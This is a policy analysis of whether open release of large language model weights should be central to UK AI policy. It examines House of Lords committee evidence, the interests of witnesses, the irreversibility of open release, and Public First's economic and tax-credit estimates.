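# Should Open Release of Large Language Models Be Central to UK AI Policy? The Evidence on Scrutiny, Economic Value and Safety

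## What open release means and what Britain is deciding

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it without the developer's help. Moonshot and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Nvidia in the United States have all released models this way. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Since 2023, British ministers, parliamentary committees, think tanks and technology companies have argued about how far the country should base its AI policy on open release, a term they have often used to mean different things.

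### What a person can do with the weights

Training starts from random weights. Software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. After a vast number of these corrections, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as an ordinary file. For a model with 24 billion weights, at two bytes each, that file is 48 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

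Customers of a closed model never get that file. They send questions to the owner's computers and receive answers. The owner can log or filter the questions, replace the model or end the service. The owner can do none of this to someone who holds the weights. A hospital with the weights can run the model in its own building, so patient notes never leave. It can also keep one version for years, so it doesn't have to retest the model for a job whenever a supplier updates it. James Drayson, who runs the British firm Locai Labs, complained in *AI Openness* (2026), a report by the open technology advocacy body OpenUK, that users of closed services cannot always be sure which model is answering them.

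Released weights are hard to inspect because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. To study them, researchers run the model and record the intermediate numbers it computes, or change some weights and see how the answers change. They can do this as often as they can afford to, without asking the developer.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Locai Labs takes open-weight models from China or from Nvidia and trains them on British legal and cultural material. The team found hardly any recorded Welsh conversations to train on, so it generated some from Welsh subtitle translations. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but it runs on the model owner's machines and under the owner's terms. Finally, the holder can share the fine-tuned model with others. OpenUK counts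 more than 200,000 derivative versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

All of this also applies to the safeguards, the trained refusals and filters meant to stop a model helping with harm. Someone who can retrain a model can try to remove them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Licences and hardware both limit what people can do with openly released models in practice. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate terms, and barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a developer makes a component available, from access, which also depends on computing resources and on how usable the component is. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer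 has, so many people use them through a company that rents out the machines, which again means sending their questions to somebody else.

### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman worked on policy at Hugging Face, which has an interest in openness, but people well outside the company have used the scheme, including a House of Lords committee, which reprinted it in 2024.

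| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing beyond what the developer chooses to announce | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with pauses for research on harms | GPT-2 (OpenAI), four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A web page or app for putting questions to the model | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for the customer's own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
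| Downloadable | The weights, but usually not the training data | OPT (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Outsiders can audit more of a model as its release becomes more open, but the developer has less control over it. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes how quickly a model is released, while the other levels describe how much of it is released. Leaks can also make a model more open than its developer planned. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Meta gave its first Llama model only to researchers, and according to OpenUK it leaked within a week.

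The step from API access to download matters most for policy, because until a model can be downloaded, its owner can still watch what users do and cut them off.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that people generally use "open source" for both the downloadable and the fully open level. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer publish the weights, the training code and enough about the data for others to recreate the system. By OpenUK's count, only five models have passed the Initiative's validation. Llama, Mistral's models and DeepSeek's R1 do not meet this definition, and the accurate name for them is open-weight models. Most of what British politicians call open-source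 AI is either an open-weight model or ordinary open-source software built around one.

Solaiman gives intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons why developers who publish a model's weights hold back its data, and adds competition and misuse for the training code. Copyright is a current problem in Britain. John Buyers of the law firm CMS, quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, explains that developers may lawfully train only on material they own or have licensed, and risk a civil suit if they use anything else. Publishing the dataset would show copyright owners which works they could sue over. Most users do not need the data, because the weights are enough to run and adapt a model. But people who want to know why a model behaves as it does, or to check what it learned from, do need it, which weakens the case for open weights as a means of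 scrutiny.

### Five policies under one slogan

A government that puts open release at the centre of its AI policy could be doing any of these:

1. keeping regulation off open releases, or exempting them from new laws;
2. preferring open models and tools in public services;
3. funding open tools, and the firms that adapt other people's models;
4. building a British open-weight model;
5. encouraging or requiring developers to publish the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

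One can favour some of these and oppose others. In *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT*, the Tony Blair Institute calls for a national open-source AI lab but argues against building a British rival to the big American chatbots. How much the British government can do also varies greatly among them, because nearly all the leading open-weight models come from abroad. Even OpenUK, which has an interest in promoting the British sector, concedes that the country has no frontier model of its own.

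Ministers have the most freedom to act in public services, because they can tell departments what to buy. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Huang, the head of Nvidia, urged Britain in October 2026 to adopt open models for critical work and not to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models. A preference for open models also raises the question of whose models to use. The MP Ben Spencer asked the Foreign Office whether it used any open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The department replied that it does not make such models available to staff on its cloud platforms (UK Parliament, *China: Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This answer is narrower than the question, but it still shows a department declining to offer its staff many of the strongest open models.

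Ministers also control public funding. In June 2026 they offered open-source developers £500,000 worth of time on public computers, as Computer Weekly reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. Others have made larger proposals. Public First's *Capability, control and growth* proposes a tax-style investment credit costing £69 million a year, and the University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) recommends tying open-source development to public computing and to adoption by public institutions. Funding cannot guarantee a supply of models to adapt. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its Qwen 3.7 generation, and Meta's newer models are closed. Weights already published stay available, but a British firm that depends on adapting them would fall behind if developers stopped releasing new ones.

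A British model would deal with that, but it would be expensive. The government controls the public money and computing, and Parliament controls copyright law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in autumn 2026 that copyright already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Buyers thinks this overstates the law, because infringement is generally a matter for a civil claim rather than a ban. Still, the risk falls most directly on developers who train in Britain. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its London case against Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

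A British model does not have to be open. The firm Cosine is building Lumen Sovereign from scratch with partners including BT, HSBC and BAE, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a "sovereign" AI model*. OpenUK reports that the government has announced investment in the model, and that a member of Cosine's founding team has indicated it will not be open source. AI sovereignty means a country's practical ability to use and control the AI it depends on, even if foreign suppliers withdraw. A closed model under British control could serve that aim quite well, but it would do nothing for outside researchers. Ministers who wanted to support both sovereignty and outside research could make public funding conditional on publishing the weights.

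The government formally controls regulation, but at present there are few AI rules to exempt anyone from. Britain has no general AI statute and leaves the matter to existing regulators. In evidence to the Lords, Bean, Kirk and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute criticised this approach for not accounting for open-source models at all, and suggested proportionate duties such as documenting models and datasets. A future law could bind developers based in Britain and people who use models there, but it could hardly stop Moonshot from posting weights on a website. Narayan conceded this in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), saying of openly distributed models that "they make it impossible to be an isolated island".

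In December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason for holding back. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. This argument is stronger for closed models than for open ones, because a company can shut off its service in one country but can't disable a file that people there have already downloaded.

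Britain has the least say over the release of frontier weights. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and the other leading developers answer to the American or Chinese government. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and can try persuasion there. Forcing companies to release weights would raise Reynolds's worry, since a company told to publish its most valuable asset could leave the British market. IPPR's *Locked in* (2026), a think-tank paper on dependence on American technology, similarly concludes that Britain is unlikely to control any chokepoint alone, even with ambitious reform, and that its best route is to pool capabilities with other middle powers.

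Much of the usual argument about open models is therefore irrelevant to Britain's decision. If Alibaba publishes a model, British companies and British criminals can both use it, whatever the government's policy. Ministers are deciding only how much British policy adds to or takes away from the benefits and harms of open models, and that effect is usually much smaller than the total.

### The debate from 2023 to December 2026

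- March 2023: the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. In July Meta released Llama 2, which put a capable model in the hands of anyone who accepted its licence.
- February 2024: after an inquiry into language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), declined to back open models over closed ones or the reverse. It asked ministers to make market competition an explicit aim and to explore a sovereign model.
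- July 2024: the new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful models in the King's Speech. No bill has followed.
- January 2025: the government issued its AI Opportunities Action Plan, from which, OpenUK complained, open source was missing. The same month the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and Nvidia's share price fell by 17%.
- June 2026: ministers announced the help for open-source developers and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. American restrictions then took away a frontier model on which British firms had started to build, an event that the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* presents as the whole case for sovereignty.
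- July 2026: the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and brought Narayan into cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close behind the best American closed ones.
- September and October 2026: Narayan (2026), in a letter to the Commons business committee's chair, kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He then said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and in the Imperial College speech of 12 October promised to legislate wherever necessary.
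- November 2026: that committee, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British policy.
- December 2026: Reynolds argued publicly against a national AI law.

Those who want open release at the centre of British policy rely on three claims. The first, about scrutiny, is that outsiders with access to the weights find faults they could not have found through a closed service, and that somebody then acts on them. The second is that open models bring Britain economic value beyond what closed models would have brought, and that enough of this extra value stays in the country to repay the public money. The third is that the marginal risk is tolerable and will remain so for as long as copies exist. Marginal risk is the extra harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing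 models and other tools already allow.

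## What expert witnesses told Parliament

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard all three claims in its 2023–24 inquiry into how language models would develop over the next three years and what Britain should do about them. It heard from 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and reported in February 2024. The witnesses included academics, officials and AI companies, and many of the companies stood to make or lose money depending on whose advice the committee took.

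### Many testers, and who fixes what they find

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records four witnesses discussing open and closed models on 8 November. One of them, Moez Draief, ran Mozilla.ai, a company from the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Draief argued that open source lets many people examine a technology, try it in different settings and supply fixes, and that fewer problems would come to light if the world relied on "a few engineers in a certain part of the world" to define safety.

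Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who devised the six-level scale of release, said that researchers trying to make a model less biased often need more access than sending it questions and reading its answers. She had met researchers, especially those studying social effects, who feared they would be unable to do their work.

John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at the University of York, doubted that openness helps when a system is too complex to understand. He wanted to know what data the developer had trained the model on and whether it resembled the setting where people would use it, rather than see two billion weights he could learn nothing from. A model that recommends treatment for adults with sepsis, for example, may give bad advice on a children's ward. He contrasted language models with the British air traffic control system that failed in 2014. Its designers had built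 the software so that engineers could analyse it, and they found the bug in 45 minutes. He said nobody knew how to do that with a language model.

This objection applies more strongly to open-weight models than to fully open ones, because developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data McDermid asked for. It weakens Solaiman's argument less, since researchers learn about a model by experimenting on its weights and don't need to read them.

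Adriano Koshiyama, who co-runs the AI auditing firm Holistic AI, said that free facial-recognition software was widely available on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that people kept using it in real products after academics had shown it was biased by race, gender and age. As far as he could tell, nobody had released a corrected version. A client of the firm, a big IT company, had wanted arguments for closed software, and this was one of them. The seller of a closed product can hire outside testers and accept liability if it fails, but nobody has to do either for free code. Yet Koshiyama later told the same session that open models had been "much easier" to audit, because the auditor did not have to negotiate with the developer's IT department.

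Draief and Koshiyama could easily both be right. Openness can help people find faults without making anyone responsible for fixing them, and the case for public scrutiny depends on faults being both found and fixed. One example from facial recognition is not enough to establish how often faults in open language models go unfixed, which requires looking at what researchers have found in those models.

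### Competition and regulatory capture

At the inquiry's first hearing, on 12 September 2023, Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge compared AI with the early internet (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said open-source software had let a young Google compete with Microsoft, and that the big technology companies now wanted closed systems because "they do not want to be disrupted". He also thought the worries about security and bad actors were serious, and said he had no clear answer to them.

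The comparison with open-source software leaves out the cost of training. A few programmers can write useful software in their spare time, but somebody has to pay to train a large model. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the London company Stability AI, put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million. He said that once someone has paid for a base model and published it, smaller firms can adapt it cheaply. Stability AI had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 within days. Brooks said its version was for a while the best open language model available and was downloaded about 300,000 times in a month. This is good evidence that a small British firm can release a competitive model quickly, but Stability AI could do so only because Meta had paid for the training and given the weights away.

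Brooks feared that AI would end up like the wider digital economy, with its "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI" an explicit policy aim.

Witnesses said less about what openness would be worth to Britain. In November Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, asked Draief for an example of why it would particularly help the British economy. Draief had described a "virtuous circle", in which large companies share their tools, more people take an interest, and the tools become easy enough for less expert firms to build on. Draief's example was scikit-learn, a free software library by American and French academics that many British businesses and public agencies use. Britain does benefit from this work, which others paid for. But scikit-learn is ordinary software for older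 kinds of machine learning, and Draief did not estimate how much the benefit is worth.

The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, had taken a more modest view in its 2023 review, concluding that a healthy market needs "a range of models pushing at the frontier", some open and some closed. So it wanted open models to compete with closed ones at the frontier, but did not ask the government to prefer them. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) later urged the authority to play a larger part in the market. Open Loop is a programme run by Meta, which built its AI strategy around publishing Llama.

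Several witnesses also warned of regulatory capture, where regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. This can happen through lobbying, because officials know too little about the technology and rely on a few industry experts, or because everyone involved has come to think alike. Open developers worry most about the cost of compliance. A safety test costs about the same for any company, so the expense is harder for small companies to bear and may make some give up. Draief said that onerous testing would leave only a few firms able to afford it. McDermid thought testing might instead encourage AI developers to compete if independent testers published scores that people could understand, just as car makers compete for better crash-test ratings.

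Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, told the committee in writing that large AI companies must not be allowed to set up a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative claims about risk. The committee agreed that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It also noted that companies were organising on both sides of the debate, with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic forming the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta and IBM backing the AI Alliance, which favours open science.

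Regulatory capture is a good reason to watch who writes the rules and to keep compliance costs low for small firms. But ministers can't use it to judge whether the dangers are real, because a company can exaggerate a serious risk to profit from the resulting rules.

### Models that nobody can recall

Google and Microsoft told the committee that they generally supported open technology but thought powerful open models were dangerous enough to need more guardrails. Google DeepMind said that once a model is openly available, people can get round any safeguard, and the spread of its capabilities is "irreversible". Getty Images, which licenses photographs, warned of "gaps in the fabric of regulations" that might let open models escape duties that applied to everyone else.

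Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, told the September hearing that both closed and open models have problems. With a closed model, the public doesn't know what data went into it, its owner can use today's profits to stay ahead, and a government that wants to use it has to send taxpayers' data to a private company. But he said a closed model has "something closer to an off switch", which an open model lacks, and that openness can speed up the whole field when safety work is already behind. He pointed out that biologists do not do open research on making viruses more dangerous, and that people had already fine-tuned open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material.

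Nobody at that hearing disputed that a model cannot be recalled once it is openly released. Brooks, whose company published its models, said so himself. He added that when one company trains an open model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds the product, it can be unclear which of them should have prevented a harm. He thought safeguards could still make misuse harder at each stage, from the model before release to the chatbot built on it and the websites where its output ends up.

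In November, Stowell asked Solaiman how anyone could test a model before deployment if its developer publishes it and private actors then fine-tune it. Solaiman replied that developers usually publish a model card, a short document describing the model and the tests they ran on it, and that Hugging Face could take weights down from its site. Neither model cards nor takedowns affect copies that people have already downloaded and changed.

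The committee had good grounds to accept that open release is irreversible, but the witnesses could not tell it how large the marginal risk would be. The committee noted that closed models are not completely safe either, since hackers or disgruntled staff might leak them.

### What the witnesses stood to gain

| Witness | Interest | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Draief, Mozilla.ai | Works with open-source AI | Keep open source thriving, with guardrails |
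| Solaiman, Hugging Face | Hosts open models | Give researchers deeper access |
| Brooks, Stability AI | Publishes weights and competes with larger closed firms | Make open innovation and competition an explicit aim |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in start-ups | Don't let large firms use safety rules to shut out rivals |
| Google and Microsoft | Sell access to closed models | Put more guardrails on powerful open models |
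| Getty Images | Licenses pictures, and was suing Stability AI | Leave no gaps in the rules for open models |
| Koshiyama, Holistic AI | Sells audits | Audit both kinds |
| McDermid, University of York | Academic who also chairs a firm in software testing | Test independently, and keep monitoring after release |
| Lawrence, University of Cambridge | Holds a chair named after DeepMind, and used to work at Amazon | Beware of large companies that want closed systems |
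| Hogarth, Frontier AI Taskforce | Government adviser who had invested in AI companies | Treat neither kind as a cure-all |

Every company in the table recommended something that suited its business. The advice can still be right. Google benefits from concern that published models can't be recalled, but it is correct that they can't be. Witnesses are more persuasive, though, when they concede something awkward for them, as Brooks did about recall and unclear responsibility. Lawrence did something similar when he criticised the kind of company that had employed him and given its name to his post.

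At the November session of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Stowell asked whether the business models of Google, Microsoft and Meta shaped their views on openness. Draief replied that these companies used to share a great deal of research but had become more closed as competition grew. Baroness Harding then asked how far the arguments on both sides were "entirely self-serving", and said she was being deliberately provocative. None of the witnesses set out what their own employer had to gain. Koshiyama described a client who wanted arguments for closed software, and McDermid talked about what inspectors need to know. Solaiman said that regulators should keep some scepticism about anyone from industry, including her.

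Hogarth had been blunter about motives in September. He said companies give away one layer of technology to weaken a rival and make their money in another, as Google did when it developed Android to catch up with Apple's iPhone. Of Meta's and Stability AI's open releases he said, "It is not altruistic." He still welcomed much of what they had released, and said he had "real scar tissue" about monopolies from suing Ticketmaster when he ran a start-up.

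Stowell also questioned Hogarth about his investments. Hogarth said he had gone through every one with the department's most senior civil servant and had given up valuable shares in AI companies to take an unpaid job. The committee found no link between his investments and government policy, but it asked for more openness about such appointments, including a public statement within six months that the person had dealt with any conflicts.

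### The committee's conclusion and the government's reply

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that releasing models without guardrails "may pose credible risks". It thought a market dominated by closed models also risked too much reliance on a few suppliers, single points of failure and concentrated power. It recommended that the government make market competition an explicit policy objective and work with the Competition and Markets Authority to keep competition in the industry under close review. The committee said new rules should not "stifle low-risk open access model providers", but that the objective did not mean "backing open models at the expense of closed, or vice versa".

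Brooks had asked for "open innovation and competition", but the committee recommended only the competition. It also limited its protection to low-risk providers, without saying who would decide which models were low-risk or how. On security, it called a complete ban on open models "disproportionate and likely ineffective". It asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release and to review how far developers could safely publish the weights, code and data of some types of model.

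The committee's conclusion that Britain "will benefit most from a combination of open and closed source technologies" went further than its evidence. In that passage, it did not estimate what Britain would gain from a mostly open market, a mostly closed one or a mixture. For the idea that open models suit Britain's smaller businesses, it relied on Draief's answer that ended with scikit-learn. It also said the country had particular strengths in mid-tier businesses, but in its own chart of about 3,170 British AI companies, 60% were micro-businesses, 28% were small and only 8% were medium-sized.

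Its advice on a sovereign model was similarly cautious. It thought that using an off-the-shelf model was too risky for government, and that government was not suited to building one from scratch. It preferred to have an outside developer build a model to a high specification, which officials would then run on secure government machines. In September, Hogarth had mentioned a cheaper option, fine-tuning an open model from the previous generation. He said it was an open question whether this was better than spending $100 million on a new one.

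Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, gave the government's view at the last hearing, on 28 November 2023. In the UK Parliament transcript, Stowell asks whether the government is open to open source, and he replies, "We are open to evidence on open source." He said ministers would be very much in favour of openness if AI could be frozen at its current level, but they worried about what would happen when models were ten times as powerful. His support was therefore conditional on models staying at their late-2023 level, which they have since far exceeded. His remarks support open release today only if the worry about more powerful models no longer applies.

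On capture, Camrose said the government would have failed if the winners in AI were just the companies that had won before. He proposed to help smaller firms with skills, computing power and public trust in AI. He did not offer the stronger internal checks that the committee later recommended, such as measuring how each new rule affected competition and bringing in outsiders to challenge officials' thinking.

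Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, sounded warmer. *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*, an opinion piece in Computing, quotes his promise of "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source". Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, gave the formal response on 2 May 2024. She agreed that open-source AI would have an important role in promoting competition and innovation, and promised that any measures against highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted" and designed to spare valuable open-source work. She pointed to a bill giving the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over digital markets, but did not adopt competition as an explicit objective of AI policy. Stowell wrote back the same day to ask again. She wanted competition "embedded within the design and review process" for new AI policies and standards, according to a notice from the House of Lords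 Communications and Digital Committee.

Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had come to power. In the official record, the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell tells ministers that they must "avoid policies that limit open-source AI development". This was broader than the committee's wording, which had protected only low-risk providers. She still wanted mandatory safety tests for the largest and riskiest models. Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, repeated Brooks's count of search engines and cloud providers and asked whether Britain had already missed its chance at the frontier. He suggested that it might do better to build on existing models, open or closed, using its own data in health, education and culture.

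The new government's position was much like the old one's. In a ministerial written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2025) credited open source with helping growth, transparency and safety research, and promised to balance these benefits carefully against the risks.

### How the forecasts turned out

The committee predicted in February 2024 that open models would multiply over the next three years. It thought they were unlikely to overtake the best closed models across a broad set of tests in that time, but would suit people who didn't need the very best. With two months left, all of this has held up. But the forecast is less reassuring than it sounded, because the best open models trail by only months, and a model that far behind can still be far more capable than anything the witnesses had seen. The committee was also right that small models would become good enough to run on a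 phone. Asked whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, Hogarth correctly chose underhyped.

The committee was unsure how competitive the market would be, and thought it plausible that a few large models would underpin many smaller ones. Something similar has happened among open models, where the many derived from Alibaba's Qwen all depend on one company's decision to publish. Draief had hoped that secrecy would not become the norm among large developers, but Meta has since moved towards it too.

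The witnesses were less able to foresee where open models would come from. Their examples in 2023 were Meta, Stability AI, France and Abu Dhabi, but Chinese companies now publish the strongest open models. At the November hearing, Stowell asked Camrose whether any Chinese company had signed up to Britain's voluntary safety testing. None had, and the companies he listed were all American except Mistral.

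## Economic models of what open AI is worth to Britain

The Lords committee did not estimate what open models were worth to Britain. In 2026 the consultancy Public First, commissioned by Meta, estimated that open-source AI could bring Britain £40 billion in extra economic growth by 2035. Supporters of an open policy also quote valuations of open-source software, such as £46.5 billion for the UK in 2020. Ministers deciding what to spend most need to know how much of this value would exist without government funding.

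### When a subsidy makes sense

Suppose a British firm could spend £1 million fine-tuning a model to check planning applications, and 200 councils would each save £20,000 by using it. The country would be £3 million better off. But if the firm published the weights, the councils wouldn't have to pay for them, and the firm might earn only £300,000 from helping to install the model. It would lose £700,000, so it wouldn't build the model. It could keep the weights private and charge for access instead, but then any council that would save less than the price wouldn't use it.

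The councils' savings are a spillover, a benefit that goes to people other than the one who paid for the work. A published model is close to a public good, because any number of people can use it at once and its maker can't easily charge them. Markets tend to supply too few public goods, which is Public First's argument for subsidising them. In the planning example, a grant of a little over £700,000 would get the model built, and the benefits to the country would comfortably exceed the cost.

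A government grant to build an open model is wasted if the firm would have built it anyway, and is poor value for Britain if most of the people who save money by using the model live abroad. It also achieves little if a foreign company already gives away an equally good model. British firms already get Alibaba's published models for free, so paying for another general-purpose model of similar quality would add very little.

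Public money could still fill gaps that foreign developers have no reason to fill, such as models for Welsh speakers or for English planning law. It could also buy insurance in case foreign developers stop publishing their models. The value of that insurance depends on how likely they are to stop and how much harm that would do, neither of which a spillover estimate can measure.

The free supply may not last. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate what model owners gain and lose by being more open. The short-term benefits were less than half the immediate costs, so owners must mostly be publishing for longer-term reasons. A company can change its mind about those, as Meta did. Chinese developers are harder to predict. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks outsiders probably cannot work out how far these companies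 depend on state subsidy. If they do depend on it, Chinese taxpayers are paying for models that British firms use, and Britain could lose that benefit if Beijing changes its policy.

### How Public First reached £40 billion

Public First counts open-weight models such as Llama as open-source AI. It began with O*NET, an American database of the tasks that people do in each occupation. A language model then rated each task on four points:

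- how likely it is that today's AI could help with it;
- whether legal, cultural or ethical concerns limit automation;
- how much fine-tuning or other customisation through open-source AI would improve the result;
- how far it depends on British data or ways of working.

For a claims handler at an insurance company, for example, the language model might rate an ordinary chatbot as good enough to write polite letters to customers, but a customised model as much better at checking claims against the company's own policies. Of these two tasks, only checking claims would then add to the estimated value of open-source AI.

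Public First matched the American occupations to British ones and used each occupation's share of the wage bill to calculate a total for each industry. It assumed that firms adopt AI along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most have it. Manufacturing, finance, and professional and business services account for much of the resulting £40 billion.

Other researchers have used similar methods to map which jobs AI might affect. The approach is reasonable for that purpose but weaker for estimating the economic value of open models. The estimate depends on the language model's ratings, and Public First does not mention checking them against how well customised models perform. The method also assumes that British workers do much the same tasks as Americans in equivalent jobs.

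A bigger problem is that Public First doesn't isolate the advantage of open models over closed ones. It says it looked for work to which open-source AI is "more technically suited", but the rating that matters measures the gain from customisation, and firms can customise closed models too. They can pay the owner for fine-tuning or give the model the company's policies along with each question. If a customised closed model would check claims equally well, the open model's only advantages are any savings, privacy and control it offers.

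*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) more usefully defines openness as something that lowers the cost of adapting a model. By that definition, an open model is worth the money it saves on adaptation compared with a closed one, plus the value of any jobs that only an open model can do. Public First appears to count the whole gain from customisation instead.

Its case study of the accountancy firm PwC has the same weakness. PwC built a system on Llama that extracts data from invoices and contracts. The system cut processing costs by 60–70% and saves about 800 hours a month, roughly the work of five full-time staff. But those savings are measured against doing the work by hand, and a closed model might have produced most of them.

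Some firms do need an open model. A car manufacturer told Public First that its sensitive data cannot leave its own servers, so it prefers models it can run there. Such cases are the best evidence for the estimate. But none of the four ratings covers whether data has to stay on a firm's own servers, so there is no way to tell how much of the £40 billion comes from these cases.

Public First calls £40 billion a lower estimate because it leaves out the savings from open models being cheaper to run. That is fair, but the estimate also counts gains that closed models could deliver, which inflates it. The published figures do not show which error is larger.

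### A yearly gain or a ten-year total

Public First describes the £40 billion as growth "over the next decade to 2035". This could mean that annual output will be £40 billion higher by 2035, or that the extra output over the ten years will total £40 billion.

Public First's figures for water supply, sewerage and waste suggest that its estimates are yearly gains, not ten-year totals. It puts the gain there at £400 million, or almost 1.2% of the sector's current value, which implies that the sector is worth about £34 billion. Public First measures that value as gross value added (GVA), the value of what a sector produces minus the inputs it bought, and statisticians count GVA by the year. The percentage makes sense if the £400 million is also a yearly figure. A ten-year total of £400 million would average £40 million a year, or about 0.12%.

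Public First names its earlier study for Microsoft, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, as a precedent for its method. That study's figures could also be read as either yearly or cumulative. It warned that slower adoption would reduce the economic impact "in 2035" by more than £150 billion, which sounds like a yearly figure. But Microsoft's *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* described the headline sum as an opportunity "over the next 10 years".

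The £40 billion is therefore probably a yearly gain that the summary describes loosely. According to the Office for National Statistics' *Non-financial business economy, UK (Annual Business Survey)* (2026), British businesses outside finance produced £1,725 billion of GVA in 2024. An extra £40 billion a year would be 2.3% of that, which is a lot for one kind of software. A total of £40 billion spread over ten years would be only about 0.2% a year.

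On either reading, £40 billion is about 7% of the £550 billion that Public First had expected from AI as a whole. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it suggests that even by Public First's estimates, Britain would get most of the benefit of AI without open models.

### The tax credit, step by step

The Public First recommendation with the most detailed costing is a tax credit for research and development (R&D) on open-source AI. A firm could claim 10% of what it spends, on top of existing R&D relief, if it agreed to publish defined parts of the product under an open licence.

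Public First estimates that British firms already spend £694 million a year on open-source AI research. It multiplied R&D spending in the industries that contain dedicated AI firms by the AI sector's share of those industries' output. But this gives a figure for all AI research, and the published method has no step that separates out the open-source part. Actual spending on open-source research may be much smaller, in which case the credit would cost less and achieve less, in roughly the same proportion.

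Public First then assumes that each £1 of credit leads firms to spend between £2.40 and £2.70 more on R&D. Its results match the midpoint, £2.55:

£694 million × 10% × 2.55 = £177 million

Total spending therefore rises to £871 million. Public First's £69 million cost is 10% of the original £694 million. But firms would claim the credit on their new research too, so the government would pay 10% of £871 million, or £87 million. Each pound of credit would then produce about £2.03 of extra research, which is below the range Public First started with.

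That range comes from Scott and Glinert (2020), *Evaluation of the Research and Development Expenditure Credit (RDEC)*, a study for the tax authority, HMRC, of companies already claiming a credit used mainly by large firms. An earlier HMRC evaluation of the separate scheme for small firms found only £0.60 to £1.28 of extra research per pound. Other researchers have found a stronger response among small firms, as high as £3.90, so the evidence is far from settled.

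None of these studies measured how firms respond to a credit that requires publication. A firm could claim the credit for research it was already going to do, as long as it agreed to publish part of the result. In that case, Britain would get more open models but no more research.

The next step contains a larger discrepancy. Public First says the credit would directly add £71 million a year to GVA, and that about 20% of R&D spending turns into productivity gains. But 20% of £177 million is £35 million, and getting £71 million would require a return of 40%.

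*The value of public R&D* (2025), published by DSIT, the former technology department, gives two 40% returns that might explain this. One is for business R&D, where each £1 a firm invests raises its own productivity by 20p a year and the rest of the economy's by another 20p. If Public First added the two 20p gains together, its "direct" gain already includes spillovers, which it may have counted again in the indirect gain.

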